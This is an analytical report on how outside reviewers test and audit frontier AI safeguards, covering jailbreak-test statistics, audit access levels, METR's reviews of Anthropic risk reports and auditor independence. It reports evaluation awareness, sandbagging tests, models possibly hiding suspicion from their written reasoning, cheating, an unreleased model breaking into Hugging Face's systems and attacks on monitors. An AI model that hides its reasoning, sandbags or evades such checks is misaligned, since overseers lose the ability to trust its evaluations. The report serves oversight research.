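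Contamination makes risk look lower in a safeguard test. If a developer has trained its model to refuse the jailbreaks it has collected, an outsider who repeats the developer's test will get the same misleadingly good result. The outsider therefore has to use attacks the developer has not seen, and to replace them for the next test once the developer has learned about them.

Faulty tasks or grading can make results too high or too low. A missing file can make a task impossible. A careless grader can reject correct work, or count a confident but useless answer to a dangerous request as a breach. The playbook treats such faults as common enough that every evaluator should look for them.

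### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They worry particularly about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, for instance to avoid restrictions on its release.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The test implied that high scores might lead the developers to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI's system card, the model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly on the main sandbagging test, despite an incentive to score below 50%. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model's written reasoning treated the task as a possible alignment test. The figure was 0% without the incentive.

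GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it does not sandbag, or because it recognised the trap. The published figures give some support to the first explanation. The model showed no clear signs of suspicion in 48% of samples, and even if all its wrong answers were in that group, it would have answered more than 99% of the group correctly. Recognising the trap could explain those correct answers only if the model was suspicious but did not write that it was.

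That possibility is hard to rule out. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. In a statement quoted by Forkast, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of testing or that its awareness might be "less visible to evaluators". METR found the same model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had been able to detect and report it, but said that much less visible misbehaviour in a future model could be a reason for more concern. The issue has since become more pressing. AISI reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

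Evaluation awareness could distort a safeguard test too. A model that recognises a red team's requests might refuse them more consistently than similar requests from real customers, so the measured refusal rate would be too high. Testers can make their requests resemble ordinary use and read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. Testers with this access can find suspicion that the model expresses, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the model was unaware of the test.

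### What 600 failed attacks can prove

Suppose that a test avoids all these problems and that 600 attacks on the safeguards all fail. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and none affects another, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have been only 5% likely:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

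The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 600 attempts the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. If one attack had succeeded, the tester would have needed about 950 attempts to support the same limit. The tester would need about 4,000 attempts without a success to support a limit of 0.075%, the stricter figure in the invented example of biological attacks.

The attempts are rarely as independent as the formula requires. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task it always fails adds almost no information. If jailbreaks behave similarly, a tester who tries 60 attacks ten times each has closer to 60 independent attempts than 600, and the limit rises to about 5%. In a report for the US standards agency NIST,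 Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models that separate the difficulty of individual test items from other sources of variation.

Even a valid limit of 0.5% applies only to a single attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 600 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The true rate is probably lower than the limit, but if the tester began by treating every possible rate as equally likely, after 600 failures there would still be a 50% chance that the next 600 attempts included a success.

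This calculation doesn't work when attackers learn from their failures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker's first attempt has a 0.001% chance of success and each failure raises the chance by another 0.001 percentage points. The 600th attempt has only a 0.6% chance of success, but the attacker has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in 600 attempts. A tester who made 600 unconnected first attempts against the same safeguards would see no successes 99.4% of the time. The tester would then correctly report a success rate below 0.5% for first attempts, even though an attacker who learns would probably get through within 600 attempts.

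Being able to reuse a successful method matters even more. If each request had an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the novice who needs 300 answers from the model would need about 60,000 attempts, or 600 days at 100 attempts a day. If the first successful method works on every later request, the novice needs about 200 attempts to find it and 299 more requests to use it, which takes about five days at the same rate. If the novice shares the method, other attackers can skip the search.

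A better unit for the test is therefore a whole campaign, in which a person or team with a stated budget keeps trying, learns from failures and reuses whatever works. Campaigns are expensive, so there will be few of them. If ten independent teams all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of such teams would succeed. That is far above 0.5%, but it concerns the right kind of attacker. Testers can get more from each campaign by recording how long it took to obtain each harmful answer, the measure Clymer and colleagues use in their safety case. They can also test how quickly the developer notices a breach and whether the method still works a week later.

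### Reporting what the result supports

If ten attack campaigns fail, a tester can conclude that ten teams of a stated skill, each with a stated number of hours, attacked a particular configuration and did not get useful answers to a particular set of requests. The tester should not conclude from this that the safeguards are robust. Under the playbook, reports should describe the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget and the methods used to draw out the system's best performance. They should also explain how the evaluators looked for reward hacking, contamination, refusals and evaluation awareness, and how any confirmed cases changed the score.

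Testers should be just as open when they change the test. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, it explained that the changes in its time horizons came mainly from the new tasks and random noise, with only a small share from new testing software. Without that explanation, readers could have mistaken a change in the measurement for a change in the models. Testers of safeguards have to withhold more, because a full account of a successful attack would help others repeat it. They can still publish how many hours the attack took, what share of requests it worked on and whether it still worked after the developer's fix, and give the method only to the developer.

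Some experiments are too costly for outsiders to repeat. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, whose files anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outside experts to review its methods and results because few organisations could have run the experiment. The experts' comments led to changes in the final training process. A review like this can expose a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers still depend on the developer's data.

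Official guidance is less developed for safeguards than for capabilities. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In July an international network of government testing bodies published a guide to running evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026), but it excludes red-teaming of safeguards. It therefore sets no minimum number of hours, teams or attempts for a safeguard test, and a developer can advertise that a test of almost any size found no failures.

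## What can outside reviewers establish with the access they get?

How much a clean test result means also depends on what the tester could see. If six hundred attacks through a customer account fail, that supports a conclusion about that product on the day of the test. It doesn't show whether the developer's own staff had already found an attack that works, whether some customers get weaker filters, or whether the company is running a more dangerous model internally.

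### What each kind of access can show

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reports that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025. A reviewer with this access can use the product and read what the company has published. They can prove that a safeguard can fail by finding one working jailbreak. But this access is a poor basis for concluding that safeguards hold, because the reviewer can't see what the model would do without its refusals or tell which test results the company left out.

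Black-box access means the reviewer can send requests to the model and read its answers, but can't see how it produces them. Evaluators who have an arrangement with the developer often get more access than customers do. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model, and those testing its biological and cyber abilities could use it with and without its safeguards. Reviewers with this access can measure dangerous abilities and attack the safeguards. They can't tell from the answers how the developer trained the model. This matters even if they can read the model's reasoning, because if the developer penalised suspicious reasoning in training, the model may have learned not to write it down.

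With grey-box access, a reviewer might also examine some of the model's internal activity, remove each safeguard in turn, and read samples of the training and testing logs. The reviewer can then look for deliberate underperformance that the model's answers don't reveal, and can rerun some of the developer's tests to see whether a published score was typical or the best of many.

Full access covers the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) as well as logs, records and staff. With the weights, a reviewer can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, then measure how much ability the refusals were hiding. With the records and staff, the reviewer can compare the company's written procedures with what people did before a release. Neither kind of access replaces the other. For example, anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss, but they contain no information about how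 OpenAI decided to release it.

The access a reviewer needs depends on the claim being checked. To check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, or how long its safeguards resist attack, a reviewer mainly needs access to the model in the right configurations. They mainly need records and people to question when checking whether the promised safeguards cover every customer and every internal use. Even with full access, a reviewer could not establish how many would-be attackers there are or how much risk society should accept.

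### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, including its reasoning; safety classifiers the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, document review, interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots completed |
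| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use; safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | Rerunning some company tests, extensive red-teaming, checks for deliberate underperformance, matching the tested model to the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; internal safety communications; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, detection of undisclosed training | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 if investment began soon |
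| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; weights and deployment settings; short-notice inspections; full access for several independent teams | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the verification system itself | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 if investment began soon |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements and expect to find only glaring problems. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, so they can detect carelessness or cherry-picked test results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company or government determined to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help verify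 an agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

A company could easily advertise an AAL-1 audit as showing more than it does. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-1 audit concludes that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. If the company left out the words "three weeks", readers might take this as proof that the system can't.

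### When one part stands for the whole company

An auditor can be right about the system under review and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

Portfolio blindness is the mistake of auditing the most visible system and overlooking riskier ones. An audit of the public Fable 5.2 would not cover the restricted Mythos 5.2. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Companies also have research models, partner previews and versions adapted for particular customers.

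Another error, configuration drift, occurs when changes to a deployed system make an earlier result out of date.

Non-compositional safety means that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack in a chat but carry out every step when a program gives it tools and feeds it the steps one at a time. A system can also be safer than the model alone. For example, OpenAI's classifier caught serious jailbreaks that had worked on GPT-5.5 itself.

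The last error is a boundary mismatch, in which a company protects its public product well but its internal systems badly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor tested. The British procedure for evaluating safeguards leaves out theft, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still have this weakness. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

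One proposal is to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware records are useful because training a large model takes a great deal of computing. If the known projects don't account for all the computing a company used, an auditor has reason to ask about undisclosed models. But auditing a whole company takes months, and someone deciding whether to release one model may need an answer sooner. A narrower review can still help with that decision if its conclusion lists the systems and risks it left out.

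### Is the tested model the deployed one?

A review is of little use if customers receive a different model from the one reviewed. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the two models match using statistical signatures, which are characteristic patterns in a model's answers. A reviewer could open ordinary customer accounts, preferably under names the developer wouldn't recognise, send the same requests to the public product and the audited version, and compare the answers.

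To test whether the public version of a model refuses as often as the audited version, a reviewer has to send both versions borderline requests, because both will refuse clearly harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the audited version refuses 50% of a set of borderline requests and the public version refuses 40%. The reviewer would need to send about 390 requests to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more.

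Comparing answers works badly if only a few customers get the weaker version. If a developer gives it to 1% of accounts, a reviewer with 20 randomly assigned accounts has an 82% chance of missing it. The reviewer would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected account. With a complete record of which customers get which configuration, the reviewer could find out much faster whether anyone gets the weaker version, if the record can be trusted.

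Cryptography offers a stricter check. The developer can calculate a hash of the file that holds the weights. A hash is a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. Matching hashes would show that the tested and deployed files are the same, but the reviewer also has to know which file the servers actually loaded. AAL-4 therefore includes hardware attestation, in which a processor produces a signed record of the software it is running. The filters and instructions around the model need the same checks, because changing them can weaken the product even if the weights stay the same.

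### Following the framework and being safe enough

Independent outside reviewers can use their access to assess whether a company is following its own safety framework, which is called a compliance review. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) is about this kind of review. Reviewers can also judge adequacy, meaning whether the framework, and what the company did under it, made the risk low enough.

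A compliance reviewer might check that the company ran the required tests on the right version of the model, switched on every safeguard it had listed, and got approval from the people named in the policy. A release could pass all these checks even if the tests were too easy or the safeguards too weak. A company could also fail the review by skipping a required signature for a model that poses no danger.

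Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn that reviews could create security risks, add costs and damage a company's reputation, though they think practices from other industries could partly reduce these problems. Companies would have to decide who conducts the review, what information the reviewer sees, how to assess compliance, what to publish, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. The paper offers minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each decision. The effect on releases matters most for outside verification, because a review that cannot influence a release can only report that the company broke its framework.

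In practice, compliance is hard to separate from adequacy. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and nobody can check compliance with that phrase without deciding how much is sufficient. The yearly review that Anthropic commissions avoids this problem by covering only procedural commitments. A company can also make compliance easier by loosening its framework, and a reviewer who checks only compliance would have no reason to object. Still, compliance reviews are worth having because their findings are hard to dispute. A company would find it harder to explain away a required test it never ran than to contest an outsider's estimate of biological risk.

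### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR starts from a report in which Anthropic argues that some risk is low, and mainly judges whether that case is adequate. In its first three reviews, METR considered separately whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported each major claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It could therefore accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

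METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) ran from August 20 to October 28. It examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's misalignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's capabilities.

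METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. By the time of publication it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic initially told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Testing the model through an API would probably not have revealed this.

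METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version, but only 3 significant and 9 minor ones when published, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, though it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute used for newer models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, which seems fair given how much METR had to accept on Anthropic's word.

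The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and was faster. METR received the unredacted report on February 11, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft on February 25. After Anthropic delivered a revised report on March 3, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was not convinced by two important parts of Anthropic's argument. The model might have recognised the alignment tests as artificial, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model's abilities were limited.

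Private information from Anthropic had mixed effects on METR's level of concern. Anthropic disclosed that its automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on covert sabotage. The flaws meant the model was probably worse at covert sabotage than reported, but also made METR slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in other experiments.

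METR examined the employee survey more closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which ran from March 6 to April 27. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that implied otherwise, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify.

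In March, METR had understood that all five then changed their answers, but further information from Anthropic showed that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, and wrote a second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey still had flaws after the count was corrected. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so a unanimous result was compatible with any risk from almost zero to 49%. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the threshold out.

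METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to show it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research.

Later in 2026, reviewers got considerably more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.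 UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the top of three tiers. At the lowest tier, evaluators such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio conduct narrow reviews.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that autumn. The first, dated October 20, reviews the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings (METR, 2026). A heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's position as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk is low.

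In the second review, of November 5, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. METR had read both the public and private versions of the risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates" how much AI development was accelerating.

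METR released a separate analysis the same day, based on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models. He said the work began well before the arrangement for embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

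An outsider could hardly have made these findings without internal data, because the public report understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold, though the review may not have been the reason.

### Tests at OpenAI and by governments

The outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss took several weeks. Reviewers saw transcripts of test runs and details of how OpenAI had trained dangerous versions of the model, and they sent back structured recommendations. OpenAI changed the training in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge whether it dismissed inconvenient advice.

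OpenAI has also let outsiders attack the internal system it uses to monitor for misaligned behaviour, which customers never see. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system and found several new vulnerabilities.

Government testers have concentrated on models and their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by CAISI and AISI before release identified safety problems that developers then fixed. In some of these collaborations, testers had more than black-box access and could see the model's reasoning and internal documents. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes' work on capabilities and biological safeguards with "concrete improvements in our systems". OpenAI does not specify the improvements there, so readers can't tell whether the institutes found small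 faults or a weakness that would have made the release unsafe.

AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards was a more definite finding. But a finding like this doesn't establish how safe the product is after the developer responds, because any fix changes the configuration that AISI tested. To learn that, AISI would have to attack the repaired version that customers receive.

AISI tested Anthropic's 5.2 model before release. Anthropic and the institute have also tried out a way of testing models inside secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but so far only on small systems that are not in production.

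### Have reviews changed any releases?

Outside reviews have changed what developers release. The gpt-oss reviewers influenced safety work that OpenAI had to finish before anyone could download the model, and the government institutes found problems that developers fixed before launch. No published account of these reviews describes a developer postponing a release because of what a reviewer found.

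METR's reviews of the 2025 pilot report and of Opus 4.6 came too late to delay the models' release. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 models as already deployed, and Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its first review of that model and for months when it finished its second. The reviews did correct Anthropic's reports and lead the company to re-examine its own evidence, which can improve the next release decision.

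The timing of the review also affected its conclusions. METR (2026) said it would have been less confident about the risk of sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A reviewer who must report before a release can't use that evidence. On automated research, METR said that without outside evidence it would have requested much more information, and might have rated some of the problems as critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. If release had depended on METR's approval, Anthropic would probably have needed a better argument than the survey.

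### The developers' case for limiting access

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes practices among the Forum's members. It describes outside assessment as valuable in the right circumstances but no replacement for a company's internal processes, and recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary.

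The forum's reasoning is partly about security. A detailed description of safeguards could help someone get around them, and a model without safeguards would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the forum says assessors should show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. It also wants to protect trade secrets such as training data and weights, and notes that outsiders may be unable to reproduce some tests exactly without access to confidential techniques or infrastructure.

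The forum is also concerned about time and the shortage of qualified people. Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of computing and work, and few organisations can do it well. The forum suggests matching the depth of a review to the danger, with limited checks for models far from a capability threshold and independent testing for those near or beyond one.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies in other industries routinely show sensitive information to outsiders. Financial auditors read confidential accounts, and security testers try to break into their clients' systems. Before a merger, a "clean team" can study the other company's secrets while staying out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises, use monitored devices, and divide the material so no one person sees everything. Secure test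 environments can also stop the developer from watching the tests and preparing its model for them.

Leaked financial accounts can embarrass a company, but leaked weights would let anyone who obtained them run the model without its safeguards, and the company could not get them back. That risk is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's own computers, but a much weaker reason to refuse reviewers access to them there. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that deep access can be practical for six people from one organisation, although leaks would be harder to prevent with a dozen organisations.

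Time need not be an obstacle if the review starts early. METR submitted its review of the Opus 4.6 report to Anthropic three weeks after receiving the report. A review that long would have fitted into the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release, provided OpenAI had the documents ready. Cost doesn't seem a strong objection for the largest developers either. The most demanding audits cost several million dollars a year, which is little for a company like Anthropic. KSL reports that Anthropic is preparing what could be the biggest stock offering ever.

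If reviewers get only the minimum necessary information and the developer alone decides what is necessary, it can withhold the record that would expose a problem. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation of disputes over what reviewers need. They also propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

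Even a reviewer with generous access may not be able to publish everything it learns. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of how fast the company's research was accelerating. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about. That argument is reasonable, but readers still have to trust METR about the evidence they cannot see.

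## Who chooses and pays the reviewer, and what makes a review independent?

When readers cannot see a reviewer's evidence, how far they can trust the reviewer depends on what the reviewer would lose by reporting bad news. A firm that owns no shares in the developer may still lose its next contract, and its employees may lose the chance of a job at the developer. A review is independent to the extent that the people who conduct it can reach an unfavourable conclusion without harming their own interests.

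Two failures outside AI show what can happen when reviewers depend on the company they review. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron, and another $27 million for other services. A dispute over the accounts would have put both sums at risk. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional committee later found that some of these employees had known of safety concerns and not told the FAA.

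### How a developer can influence a review

Reviewers who need confidential information from an AI company usually work under a contract written for that review. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence what a review covers, when it happens and what the reviewer publishes. Most of the proposed remedies come from their paper, and the rest from AI companies and assurance firms.

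| What the developer controls | How it could soften a review | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Hiring whichever evaluator has been most lenient | Standard terms for all reviews, accreditation, a body that audits the auditors |
| Payment | Offering more work to a reviewer who causes no trouble | Disclosure of financial ties, pooled funding |
| Scope | Leaving out the riskiest system | A reviewer who can widen the scope, and a report that lists what it left out |
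| Timing | Commissioning the review too late to affect a release | Reviews that start automatically after a major change or serious incident |
| Access | Withholding the record that would expose a problem | Access that matches the level of assurance, with outside mediation of disputes |
| Publication | Cutting or delaying unfavourable findings | A standard report, with the full version going to the board and sometimes to regulators |

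Disclosure is the easiest remedy to introduce. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that reviewers should declare their commercial relationships before they start and have another expert check the quality of their work. She is particularly concerned about firms that help design a company's controls and then review them. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Enron's auditor, Andersen, still had one even though Enron had told its shareholders what it paid the firm.

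Readers need the same information about the people who propose the remedies. Desai's firm sells AI assurance. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits but does not conduct them. AVERI's funders include an AI insurer and some employees of frontier AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). His co-authors on the paper include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers. Many of these people stand to gain from more auditing, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

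Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a reviewer who accepts a narrow scope or a veto over publication. The terms would still have to let the developer correct mistakes. METR dropped several objections to Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 after Anthropic revised it. Outsiders can judge a reviewer's decision to drop objections only if the reviewer explains what prompted it.

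Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between AI companies and the organizations that review them. Kahn reports that people qualified to audit AI often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit, and a reviewer who hopes for such an offer has a reason to go easy on the company. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions. But these would also delay reviews by former employees, who know best where to look for problems. A two-year wait, for example, would have kept Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, from auditing the company until October 2026.

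Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund and somebody else pays the reviewers from it. Anthropic supports the idea, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom campaigns for independent checks on AI and funds AVERI. A pool does little good if each company still picks its own reviewer, because a lenient reviewer would still attract more work.

Insurers, investors or large customers could also pay for reviews. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate review, since it loses money if a flattering one leads it to charge too little. But insurance policies cap payouts. An insurer that would owe at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it would press hardest for protection against smaller, more frequent losses.

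Accreditation would let a public or professional body decide who is qualified to audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest several grades of certificate, with separate endorsements for specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw certificates and would have its standards approved by the government. Their model is the body the United States created in 2002, after Enron, to decide who may audit public companies' accounts and to investigate and fine auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note that three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives,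 so they tested one.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who measures their air and water pollution in three seasons. The factories in the study chose and paid their auditors. The rules already included some of the remedies now proposed for AI. The state regulator certified audit teams and rechecked their qualifications every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

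These rules did not produce honest reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 factories for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

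- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditors' readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

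Near the end of the second year, engineers also checked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low readings.

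The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution under the new incentives, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms. Some misreporting continued, as 39% of auditors' particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

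In response, the factories' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with rechecks.

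### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, certificates, limits on repeat work and the threat of punishment were too weak to keep audits accurate while the client chose and paid the auditor. An AI review system that adopted only those remedies would resemble the one that failed. However, the Gujarat figures don't measure how often AI evaluators slant their findings. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which is very different from reporting a factory as clean without measuring anything.

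Random assignment would be harder in AI because there are fewer reviewers and they are less interchangeable. An expert in biological weapons can't replace a team that breaks into computer networks. An outside body could still choose among the qualified groups in each field, or at least prevent a developer from rejecting a group that had criticised it.

Random rechecks would also deter AI safeguard reviewers less than factory auditors. If an auditor invented the results for 15 factories and each had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, there would be a 96% chance of at least one recheck. For a reviewer that invented the results of two large AI reviews in a year, the chance would be only 36%. Because there would be so few reviews, a second team should probably recheck part of each one.

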